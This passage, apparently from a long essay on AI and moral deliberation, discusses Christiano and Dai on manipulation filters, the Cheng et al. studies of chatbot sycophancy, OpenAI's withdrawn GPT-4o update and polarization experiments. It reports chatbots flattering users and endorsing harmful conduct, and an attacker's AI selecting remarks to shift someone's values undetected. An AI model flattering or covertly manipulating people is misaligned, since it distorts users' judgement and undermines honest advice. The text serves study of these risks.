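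He describes two ways in which those standards could drift. People use beliefs partly as signals, so habits of reasoning may change as fashions do, for reasons unrelated to truth. New technology, such as cable news and social media, can also disrupt old habits without anybody intending it. In the past, some groups found unusually effective habits by chance, and competition spread them. If competition ends but the drift continues, nothing obvious would correct it. Communities might avoid the second kind of drift by isolating themselves from new technology, but Dai doubts that many would choose isolation.

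A related worry is about people's motivation to deliberate. Much of what people think and say helps them look intelligent or loyal, and so win jobs, allies and partners. One commenter asked what would happen to deliberation once AI assistants took over competing for these things. People might think more honestly, or they might lose interest in deliberating.

Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of the permanent decline Dai feared. In many historical cases of decline, violence and insecure property played an essential part, and a decoupled world would have much less of both. He raised one possible counterexample himself, that Communist China may have changed course only because it was failing to solve basic material problems. A society that provided a high quality of life for everyone would get no such warning. But he saw little evidence for this explanation either.

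Dai answered that nobody can have direct evidence about the far future, and pointed to what he saw around him after the 2020 US presidential election. In local policy discussions, people weighed arguments differently according to the speaker's race and sex. On the other side of politics, several people close to him were certain that hacked voting machines had stolen the election, and he could not talk them out of it. These are anecdotes from a highly competitive society, so they weaken the case for competition as a safeguard as much as the case for doing without it. Dai also asked what would make people snap out of bad ideas. This question is harder to dismiss, because decoupling removes one of the few mechanisms anyone has named.

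### Two guesses about the cost

Dai asked Christiano what fraction of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate correctly. Dai was thinking of people who never recover from a bad idea, and of people who fall for one and then have their AIs lock it in. His own answer was over 50 per cent.

Christiano guessed that 10 per cent would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to "hard" ones. He thought competitive pressure might halve the easy losses but would not prevent most of the hard ones.

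On these figures, competition would reduce the overall loss from 20 per cent of the total value to about 15 per cent, or slightly less if it also prevented a few hard failures. Decoupling gives up that gain, so it is worthwhile only if competition would destroy more than 5 per cent of the total value by distorting what people care about. Christiano didn't put a figure on that damage, but his preference for decoupling implies that he thinks it is larger than the gain.

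The same calculation isn't possible for Dai, because he didn't estimate how much of the loss competition would prevent. If it prevented half of a 50 per cent loss, it would save 25 per cent, and the loss from decoupling would be five times as large as on Christiano's figures. The choice between their positions therefore depends heavily on numbers that neither derived from data. Christiano called his estimate a guess and warned that the concept is not sharply defined. He still rated bad deliberation as comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that it receives between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment.

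### Could AI filters catch manipulation?

Communities would have less need to separate if AI could detect manipulation. Christiano and Dai discussed this in another exchange, after Dai asked how people could avoid hostile messages without blocking all communication from outside.

Christiano expects that automated systems would read most messages first and either tell the recipient what effect a message was meant to have or advise against reading it. Senders would often have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so an attack would cost them something even if the victim discovered it late. He compares this to computer security, which is difficult but not hopeless, and where some people protect themselves better than others. The people who are easiest to manipulate would lose their influence over the future for a while, but he expects many to regain it, for instance through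 states that still care about their welfare.

Dai responded with a difficult case in which an attacker tells an AI to talk to Christiano, perhaps for years, until he believes a certain moral theory and spreads it to his friends. Each message looks like part of an ordinary conversation about ethics, so it is unclear how a filter could distinguish the AI from a friend who sincerely holds the theory.

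In reply, Christiano set out a simple model. *X* is the judgement a person would reach after idealized deliberation. Nobody can deliberate that way, so the person's AI observes *X'*, the judgement that realistic deliberation produces. The AI then acts on *X''*, its best estimate of *X*. An attacker sends a message *M* to distort *X'* and, through it, *X''*.

Suppose Alice is deciding what share of her income to give away, and her AI estimates that she would settle on 10 per cent after ideal deliberation. Bob sends her a message that his AI predicts will lower her answer to 6 per cent. If her AI has all the information Bob's has, it makes the same prediction. When Alice reads the message and says 6 per cent, her answer gives her AI no new evidence about *X*, so its estimate stays at 10 per cent. If she said 8 per cent instead, her AI might raise its estimate, because her answer was higher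 than it had predicted.

The general result follows from the basic rule of probability that an estimate using all the available information can't be expected to move in a known direction. If an AI could foresee the movement, it would already have adjusted its estimate. Bob can still change *X'*, but as long as Alice's AI has all his information, he can't shift *X''* in a direction he can predict. The AI also takes into account that Alice's answer is a poorer guide to *X* after she reads *M*. Christiano concludes that detecting a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as creating one.

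He lists several complications. Nobody has a definition of the idealized process. A well-designed AI would defer to Alice in some ways rather than treat her opinions only as evidence. Other people's views are also evidence about *X*, so an attacker who knows more about those people has an advantage.

The last complication leads to the gap he admits. Suppose Bob's AI drafts twenty natural remarks about charity and sends the one most likely to lower Alice's figure. Any of the twenty would be harmless alone, but if Bob's AI chooses this way every time, the errors add up. Alice's AI can tell that each remark pushes her figure down, and it may eventually notice a pattern. But it never sees the nineteen discarded drafts, so it can't be certain whether Bob is selecting remarks or whether an honest discussion of charity would have gone the same way.

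Christiano thinks this can happen only when the right conclusion depends on something other people know but Alice and her AI don't, or when she has reason to defer to a process that involves other people. She also has the most to gain from talking to other people in these situations, so the gap affects the conversations that a filter would most need to protect.

Dai's case also casts doubt on the assumption that attacker and defender are equally capable. The attacker only has to predict what will persuade Alice, while the defender has to judge whether it *ought* to persuade her. Dai thinks no AI could do this reliably for a philosophical claim without understanding which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth. He calls this missing subject metaphilosophy. In more recent comments, Dai adds that AI may learn persuasion faster than philosophy, because AI training relies on large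 amounts of data or quick feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. Persuasion is easier to practise because a persuader can soon see whether people have changed their minds.

Dai also fears what would happen if people trusted the filters. He imagined a filter that predicts what an uncompromised person would naturally say and treats anything unusual as a possible attack. Christiano said he had a different kind in mind, which would examine the effects of a message rather than the sincerity of its sender. But he agreed that the two kinds of filter would look much the same in Dai's difficult case.

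Suppose Bob, after months of honest thought, changes his mind in a direction that no model predicted, and drafts a message to Alice about it. His AI warns him that the message will make Alice's AI suspect that someone has compromised him, and that her AI may block him. He decides not to send it. If enough people did the same, moral progress would depend on which changes of mind the models predicted and the filters let through. The filters would also be hard to correct, because anyone who proposed a better one might look like an attacker trying to get past the old one.

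Lang's personal adviser has a milder version of this problem. Its user can argue with it, whereas Bob may never get the chance to argue with Alice.

Christiano answered that people should postpone shared moral deliberation until the period of rapid technological change is over. Until then, they could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He worried that people might go on arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to interfere and, to a lesser extent, that communities might not regain their trust in one another afterwards. But good filters were supposed to make it easier for communities to meet again, which is where the second problem arises.

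### Would separate communities reach the same values?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organization Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that communities that can't safely persuade one another are unlikely to reach the same conclusions independently. If they did, their agreement would be reassuring, because none could have talked the others into it.

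They compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, which may be why people's values seem fairly similar. With advanced AI, people could reflect for much longer, alter their own minds and consult AI advisers trained in different ways.

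Much of today's agreement also concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. A person who values only pleasure and a person who values satisfied preferences both want to cure disease. Once they have cured it, the first might want to make everyone blissful, even if that left people with hardly any preferences to satisfy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people often conform because they would be worse off if they didn't. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressured it intensely. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The case supports Dai's claim that outside pressure shapes moral views, although it doesn't show that pressure makes them more accurate. It also suggests that decoupling would remove one force that has kept communities' values similar.

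The walking analogy holds only if nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. If moral realism is right, and some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, people who reflect separately might converge on those truths. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that realism makes convergence more likely, but doubt that it would be enough. The correct morality might strike most people as alien. People might believe it but not act on it, or avoid learning about it because they suspected it would be demanding. Many would consult only advisers who shared their outlook, as politicians tend to do now.

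If there is no such truth, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect agreement, because reflection leaves too many choices open. Even two people who became utilitarians and wanted to create as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, such as how far to trust their first intuitions. Gloor similarly allows that a person's values may be under-defined. On this view, two communities could return with different values without either having made a mistake.

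MacAskill now estimates that humanity, if it survives, will achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could. Dai says he is similarly pessimistic but is reluctant to give a number. Both judgements cover every way the future could fall short, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier guesses about deliberation. Dai's reasons do concern deliberation, however. He thinks most people lack the raw ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks solving this probably requires a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone accepts it.

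### Trade without agreement

Communities that never agree could still bargain. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that agents with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one wins everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a future in which most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted.

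Two communities could also pool their resources to create something they both value. If one cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they might build a society whose members are blissful and wise. They could do this without persuading each other, which makes trade attractive for groups that have learned to distrust each other's arguments.

Trade works badly when both sides always want more of the same thing. A community that values each extra galaxy as much as the last will not gladly give any up. Groups with similar outlooks may find it harder to bargain than groups with very different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both care about worship but worship different gods, and each could probably strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other.

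Threats are more dangerous. If one community cares about animals and another doesn't, the second could threaten to mistreat animals unless the first hands over resources. Even if the first community always gives in, it loses much of what it could have used for good. If the second carries out even a small share of its threats, the harm could outweigh a great deal of good, at least on moral views that give more weight to suffering than happiness. A few powerful people could also shut minorities out of the bargaining, and a majority could ban things that only a minority values.

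Moorhouse and MacAskill still consider trade, combined with partial agreement, the most promising route to a very good future. But it depends heavily on the balance of power when people bargain, and Christiano fears that balance could shift while they are still talking.

### Limits on commitments and safer forms of competition

Christiano thinks the easy failures in his estimate come mainly from the ability to lock in a bad view. A community that adopts a mistaken creed can recover if its members remain free to reconsider, but it may never do so if, in its first enthusiasm, it orders its AIs to enforce the creed on every later generation. He is therefore inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible, though he accepts that this is paternalistic. The limits would have to apply to free societies too, because he regards totalitarianism as only a small part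 of the danger and isn't sure that a global democracy would be any less likely to lock in a mistake.

The limits could conflict with trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that superintelligent AI will make unbreakable contracts possible, so that groups can bargain without trusting each other. A ban on all binding commitments would rule out these contracts, along with the early promises that might protect whichever of Alice and Bob turns out weaker. A narrower rule might allow two communities to divide territory permanently but forbid either from fixing what its descendants must believe. But a permanent division of territory also restricts what later generations can do if they change their minds. Another compromise is to let commitments expire, and *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open.

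Christiano would also like to keep some of the discipline of competition, provided that people compete in relatively safe ways. He would much rather have states compete to be good places to live than fight wars. He also raises the possibility of restricting people temporarily, until they have shown a fairly high level of competence. He presents these as ideas for people to decide on together and says he has no settled view.

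Either approach requires an authority above the separate communities to stop them from starting wars, cancel forbidden commitments and decide who is competent enough to be free of the restrictions. This authority would have fewer powers than the administrator of a sanctuary, but anyone who captured it could declare opponents incompetent or forbid only the commitments they disliked. If Dai is right about most people's ability to reflect, a demanding test could also leave most of humanity under restrictions meant to be temporary for a very long time.

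Competition over living conditions would preserve one of the pressures that Dai credits with spreading good habits of reasoning, since societies copied their neighbours partly to match their standard of living. A community that believed in useless medicine or unworkable economics would probably lose out. But competition would do much less to correct a moral mistake whose victims can't complain or leave. A country can be rich, healthy and pleasant to live in while it keeps billions of chickens in factory farms, and people choosing where to live may not reject it for that reason.

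## Chatbots that agree with their users: what a market rewards

People choosing an adviser, like people choosing a country, may care about something other than its moral quality. If competing providers ran reflection environments, they would learn what to offer from what people picked. The closest existing market is the one for AI chatbots, whose users already bring them personal and moral questions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talk to AI instead of people for "serious conversations", and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice.

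### How often chatbots take the user's side

In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues published an article in *Science* that adds a third experiment to the two in an earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). They study "social sycophancy", which means affirming the user's actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her.

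The researchers tested 11 models, including systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on three sets of prompts. They used a language model to sort the replies and calculated how often each system explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

In one set of 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of cases. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. They seem to mean percentage points, because their chart shows the gap as a difference from the human rate. That would put the models' rate at about 87 per cent. The headline finding that AI affirms users 49 per cent more often than people do has the same ambiguity.

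Another set came from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts whose writers had lost the vote, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The human rate is zero only because the researchers chose the posts this way, so any adviser with independent judgement would have scored higher. But independent judgement is unlikely to explain siding with the writer half the time, and the finding held when the researchers used hired raters as the standard instead.

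The remaining 6,560 prompts described potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed 47 per cent of the acts on which they took a clear position. The rate excludes replies that took no clear side, so for a typical model it covers only 1,432 replies. Cheng and colleagues found in the preprint that also counting implicit approval didn't change the overall picture. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

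### What agreement does to people

The three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit post whose writer most voters had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed the writer's conduct or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to endorse their conduct or to disapprove of it. The endorsing version agreed with users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

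People who discussed a real conflict with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing or changing their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, at 1.5 to 2 points for being right and 1 to 1.5 for repair, perhaps because people hold less firmly to a position they have only imagined. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, and found that 75 per cent of those given disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those given endorsement.

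Participants nevertheless preferred the endorsing adviser. They rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again (13 per cent more likely in the experiment on real conflicts). Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". Endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may have made it harder for participants to notice what was missing.

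Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not detectably weaken its effect. A warm, human-sounding style made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The endorsement affected both, so a chatbot could in principle be friendly without distorting anyone's judgement.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so they can't show how much of the gap came from endorsement making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them humbler. They also measured people's views straight after one exchange, so it is unknown whether the effects last, though other experiments have found moral shifts that last two weeks. Cheng worries that, over the longer term, people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations (Stanford, 2026).

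The design has another weakness as a test of a market, because each participant met only one adviser, paid nothing and merely stated an intention to return. Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI models commercially, had people compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 directly. Its evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o, which the company described as a "sycophantic friend", to GPT-5, which it described as a "polite professional". This supports the same conclusion, though a small difference in a vendor's own test is modest evidence.

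### GPT-4o: withdrawn, restored and retired

GPT-4o became available in ChatGPT in May 2024 and was the default model for most users until August 2025. OpenAI trains such models partly on scores that combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. In an update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

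According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes probably weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for that day had described the model as "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

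A few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of ordinary users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions and afterwards called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI responded quickly to its monitoring and user feedback, changing the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints from users, AI experts and former executives that the chatbot was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI doesn't mention customers leaving, and they had little time to leave. Complaints prompted the kind of correction that competition is supposed to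 produce. The reactions of people trying the product, which were the closest evidence to an ordinary market test, had favoured the faulty version.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would probably help with flattery that people tire of, but it would help less with an adviser that has talked someone into a comfortable moral view, since that person may stay satisfied for years. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when trial users like it. The second promise means overruling customers' immediate preferences, which is closer to what a good administrator would do than to what a market rewards.

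In August 2025 OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and, without notice, removed GPT-4o and several other models from its consumer apps, switching existing conversations to the new model. OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" (Dataconomy, 2025), and many users were unhappy. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role play and "emotional nuance", and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt all three.

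The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August every paying user had it. The company also made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases such as "good question". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports OpenAI's claim that internal tests found no increase in flattery.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers preferred its "conversational style and warmth" and needed more time to move creative work elsewhere, but that newer models now had more personality and adjustable warmth, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that some of these users protested, partly because they found the newer model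 cold. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one user who called the model a "vital accessibility aid" and another who said it was important to people with chronic illness and disabilities. OpenAI retired the model as planned, although business and education customers could use it inside custom chatbots until April.

The people who demanded the chatbot back asked for warmth, creative help and time to adapt, and OpenAI had withdrawn the most sycophantic version months earlier. Their demand therefore doesn't show that they wanted flattery. Some may still have missed being agreed with and not recognized it, just as the participants who called an endorsing chatbot "objective" didn't think they were choosing flattery.

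The figure of 0.1 per cent is also ambiguous. It doesn't show how many people would have preferred GPT-4o, because only paying users could choose it, and they had to select it from a menu. If OpenAI still had the 700 million weekly users that Willison mentioned in August 2025, 0.1 per cent would be about 700,000 people. But most users evidently did not insist on GPT-4o after OpenAI changed the default.

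### Why agreement can pay

The worry that persuasive AI is profitable starts from the finding that people return to chatbots that agree with them. Returning users buy subscriptions or see advertisements, and their ratings help train the next model, which becomes more agreeable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a model can win approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge its answers instead of giving better ones. A company that keeps whatever its users rate highly can make its chatbot more agreeable without meaning to, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

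A provider could also sell its influence to others. Since AI outdid professional canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a business would presumably pay for similar help with its sales. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements for American adults on its free plan and its cheaper Go plan. It says that advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers or see anyone's conversations, and that no advertisements appear in chats about health, mental health or politics. If personalization is on, however, OpenAI can use a person's current and past chats to choose which advertisements to show. These limits address the most obvious abuses, but they are the company's own rules. Even if it keeps them, advertising gives it a reason to want longer and more frequent conversations.

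The evidence supports the first steps of this argument better than the last. Cheng and colleagues show that people like agreement and say they would return for more, but they didn't measure revenue. A scandal can also cost a company more than flattery earns it. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days and then launched a less agreeable model as its flagship, which it probably wouldn't have done if only immediate approval mattered.

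### Concentration and its causes

A few companies provide most of this advice. In October 2026 ChatGPT (56.6 per cent), Google's Gemini (24.7 per cent) and Anthropic's Claude (11.7 per cent) together had 93 per cent of web visits to the seven largest chatbots. These figures come from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released its faulty update in April 2025, so a training mistake at one company could reach more people within two days than any state's citizens' convention.

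ChatGPT's lead over other chatbots has shrunk. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* reports that Gemini's share rose from 7.3 to 26.7 per cent over the same twelve months, and Claude's from 1.4 to nearly 8 per cent. The ranking also depends on the measure. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had about 3 per cent of web traffic in those figures, but Fortune (2026) put its share at 15.2 per cent in data on apps, up from 1.6 per cent a year earlier.

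None of these figures shows why people use a particular chatbot. At least four reasons are possible, and they have different implications for a market in reflection environments.

- **Quality.** If people choose the adviser that helps them most, concentration may be a sign that the market is working. But a chatbot can win users with its coding or its web search, and these don't make it a better moral adviser. People who pick one product for everything get its moral advice as part of the package.

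- **Defaults.** Willison observes that many users stayed with GPT-4o for a year because it was the default, even though better models were on the menu. The same inertia probably helped to move most of them to its successors. A company could use it to give people a more candid adviser than they would have picked, or a more manipulative one.

- **Stored history.** Since January 2026 ChatGPT has been better at finding details from a subscriber's past conversations. Someone who has spent a year discussing her marriage with it would have to explain everything again to a rival. OpenAI has also seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens generally. In those cases, the feature that makes an adviser harder to leave also makes it less honest. A right to take one's records to another provider would reduce the cost of leaving, but it could carry the old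 adviser's picture of the user along with them.

- **Price.** A free service attracts people who can't or won't pay, and they have less control over what they get. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it did so for subscribers only. In a market for reflection environments, the people who could pay might get an adviser of their choice, while everyone else got the one that advertisers supported.

### An illustration: pleasantness against correction

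A small model shows how users' priorities and the number of providers might interact. Suppose each provider's share of users is proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *p* + *wq*, where *p* is how pleasant the adviser is, *q* is how well it corrects people's mistakes, and *w* is the weight users give to correction when they choose. The numbers are invented.

Provider A is pleasant and corrects nothing (*p* = 2, *q* = 0). Provider B is unpleasant but corrects people well (*p* = 0, *q* = 2). If users give correction a weight of only 0.2, A scores exp(2), or about 7.39, and B scores exp(0.4), or about 1.49. A's share is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.49), or 83 per cent. The table gives this result and three variations, including one with a third provider, C, that is pleasant and also corrects people.

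| Providers | Weight on correction (*w*) | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 83% |
| A and three providers like B | 0.2 | 62% |
| A and B | 1 | 50% |
| A and C (*p* = 2, *q* = 2) | 0.2 | 40% |

Adding two more candid providers leaves A with most of the market, and A falls just below half only when there are five providers like B. If *w* is raised to 1, A and a single rival split the market evenly. In this model, competition makes candour available, but what users care about largely determines how many of them choose it. Provider C does well because it offers the correction without being any less pleasant.

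The formula probably exaggerates the benefit of adding rivals. It assumes that each newcomer takes users from A and B in proportion to their size, whereas a close copy of B would take most of its users from B. It also assumes that *w* is the same for everyone and never changes. If flattery convinces people that they are right, they have less reason to look for correction, so using A could lower their *w*. At *w* = 0, A's share against B rises to 88 per cent.

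The experiments don't supply realistic values for any of these quantities. Market share also doesn't measure harm, since a person who uses A only for recipes loses little. The even split at *w* = 1 results only from giving A's pleasantness and B's corrective value the same score.

### The case for leaving it to the market

A defender of competition can point out that users do leave. PPC Land reports that Claude's share of traffic grew from 6.0 to 8.9 per cent in about a month in spring 2026. No court or regulator had to act first, and people who disliked the change to GPT-5 could turn to other companies. People inside a sanctuary that replaced its adviser overnight would have had nowhere to go.

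Some of the apparent movement between providers may reflect growth in the market. Visits to generative AI websites rose by 70 per cent in a year, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. If ChatGPT's share fell from 78 to 54 per cent over the same period, its visits would still have increased by nearly a fifth, so much of the change could come from new users choosing its rivals. Some existing users probably left as well, since Fortune reported that visits to ChatGPT in January 2026 were still below their October 2025 peak. But traffic figures can't show whether anyone left in search of more honest advice. Anyone who did might not have found it immediately, because the high endorsement rates that Cheng and colleagues reported were averages across models from several competing companies.

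Rivals could also sell candour. People already pay editors and personal trainers to tell them unwelcome things, and a company could build a reputation for doing the same. OpenAI offers a "candid" style, and since December 2025 it has let users turn the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm up or down. A provider that was both warm and candid would resemble C in the illustration. The finding that tone alone didn't distort people's judgement suggests this might be possible.

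Unlike an editor's client, who can see the draft improve, a person whose moral views have improved may notice only that they are less comfortable. An optional candour setting appeals mainly to people who already suspect they need it, and given the bias blind spot, many who would benefit most will leave it off. A defender of competing providers can reply that people who enter an environment to reflect on their values are likely to care more about correction than people who open a chatbot to plan a holiday. That seems plausible, but the chatbot studies don't test it.

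Independent ratings could give people information they can't get from their own impressions. A tester could run the same few thousand prompts through every chatbot and publish how often each one endorsed conduct that most people condemn. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require such an audit before release, because they doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy. Their finding about labels suggests that a warning beside each answer may do little, but a rating could still influence which provider people choose.

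A rating also needs a standard, and whoever sets it gains some power over every provider that wants a good score. Cheng and colleagues used the judgement of Reddit voters, which they acknowledge may reflect the norms and biases of a particular population. Those votes are a reasonable guide to whether someone behaved badly at a wedding, but a poor one for someone whose moral views are ahead of their neighbours'. If a man in a slaveholding town had asked whether he was wrong to help enslaved people escape, most of the town would have said yes, and an adviser who supported him would have been rated sycophantic.

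## Like-minded groups in deliberation experiments

The man in the slaveholding town would have found it easier to keep helping people escape if a few friends had agreed with him. His neighbours who defended slavery had plenty of friends who agreed with them, which probably made them surer of themselves too. If people could choose among providers, many would choose like-minded company. That choice matters much more if the company changes their beliefs than if it only makes them comfortable.

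According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2009), members of a group who already lean one way tend to hold a more extreme version of that view after discussing it. Psychologists call this group polarization. For example, six neighbours who each think factory farming is somewhat wrong may decide after an evening together that it is monstrous. Despite the name, this can happen without anyone on the other side taking part.

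### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Sunstein and two colleagues tested the idea in Colorado in 2005 (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). They recruited 63 people who called themselves liberals or conservatives. The liberals came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the conservatives from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups of about six people from the same city.

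The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative, so the discussions left the two cities further apart. Opinions within the groups also became more alike, which is a separate change. For example, if three hypothetical people rate a policy 6, 7 and 9 out of 10 before a discussion and 8, 9 and 9 after it, their average rises from 7.3 to 8.7 and the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrinks from three points to one. This narrowing of opinion may do more damage in the long run, because the person who gave a 6 was the most likely to raise an objection.

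Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that participants' anonymous statements also became more extreme and more uniform. The shift therefore can't be explained entirely by people going along with the group in public and keeping their doubts to themselves.

The experiment was small and had no mixed groups for comparison, but the groups in the two cities moved in opposite directions on the same questions. They should have moved the same way if discussion had only made people better informed or pushed everyone towards one answer.

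### Why agreement pushes people further

One explanation is that like-minded people share a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose six people each know three arguments for banning factory farms that the others don't, and all six know the same argument against. After they share these, each will know 18 arguments for a ban and one against it. They could weigh every argument fairly and still come away more convinced. People also tend to examine arguments against their own view more harshly than arguments for it. In a mixed group, people who disagree with that view have a motive to examine the arguments for it.

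Another explanation is social comparison. People want the group to accept them, so they move towards its apparent view, and some go a little further in the direction the others admire. If everyone tries to be slightly more committed than average, the average keeps rising.

People also gain confidence from agreement. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen 2018) gives the example of someone who believes in the Paleo diet and gathers a circle of trusted advisers because they believe in it too. Their agreement should hardly count, since he selected them for it. Suppose he starts out thinking the diet is as likely as not to be the best one, then meets five people who have looked into it independently. Each is twice as likely to favour the diet if it is the best as if it isn't. If all five favour it, the odds that it is the best double five times, from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of about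 97 per cent. But if he chose the five because they favoured it, the odds should stay at 1:1, because they would have agreed with him either way. The same applies to a person who tries several AI advisers and keeps the ones that share her view.

### A Finnish experiment with rules

In 2012, researchers in Finland tested whether the ordinary safeguards of a citizens' forum would prevent polarization. They mailed a survey about immigration to 12,000 randomly chosen adults in the Turku region and received 4,681 replies. They used fourteen questions to score each person from 0, the most hostile to immigration, to 14, the most favourable. They left out people near the middle and invited the others to a day of discussion.

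The experiment had 207 participants. The researchers assigned them at random either to a like-minded group or to a mixed group of four opponents and four supporters of immigration. This produced five groups of opponents, ten of supporters and eleven mixed ones. Another 369 volunteers only filled in the surveys.

Each day began with a briefing on basic facts, such as where immigrants to Finland came from and how they could obtain a residence permit. The organizers left out politically contested material such as crime statistics. A trained moderator then read out rules about respecting other opinions, giving reasons for one's own and staying open to different points of view. Participants proposed themes and talked for a little over three hours. The moderator stepped in only when somebody dominated or fell silent, or when the conversation flagged. The organizers never told participants what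 views the rest of their group held.

Opponents of immigration in like-minded groups became less hostile on average. Their mean score rose from 5.05 to 5.72 during the day and had reached 6.15 three weeks later. Opponents in mixed groups moved further that day, from 4.33 to 6.12. Supporters in like-minded groups polarized slightly, although the change was barely statistically significant, and the views of supporters in mixed groups did not change.

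Opponents who stayed at home also became more favourable, by 0.49 points, perhaps because the survey had made them think, or because extreme scores drifted towards the middle, as they may have done in the Hong Kong experiment. Subtracting this change leaves only 0.18 of the 0.67 points for the like-minded groups, compared with about 1.3 for the mixed ones. Supporters who stayed at home became less favourable by 0.51 points, so the supporters who talked among themselves ended up more than half a point above where they might otherwise have been. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that like-minded opponents didn't polarize, but much weaker evidence that talking to one another made them more moderate. The further rise over the next three weeks can't be compared with any change among the people at home, because they did not answer that survey.

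| | Colorado, 2005 | Finland, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 self-described liberals and conservatives from two cities | 207 people from a random sample of one region |
| Like-minded groups | Liberals; conservatives | Opponents of immigration; supporters of immigration |
| Mixed groups | None | 11 |
| Subject | Global warming, affirmative action, civil unions | Immigration |
| Information from organizers | None | Balanced briefing on basic facts |
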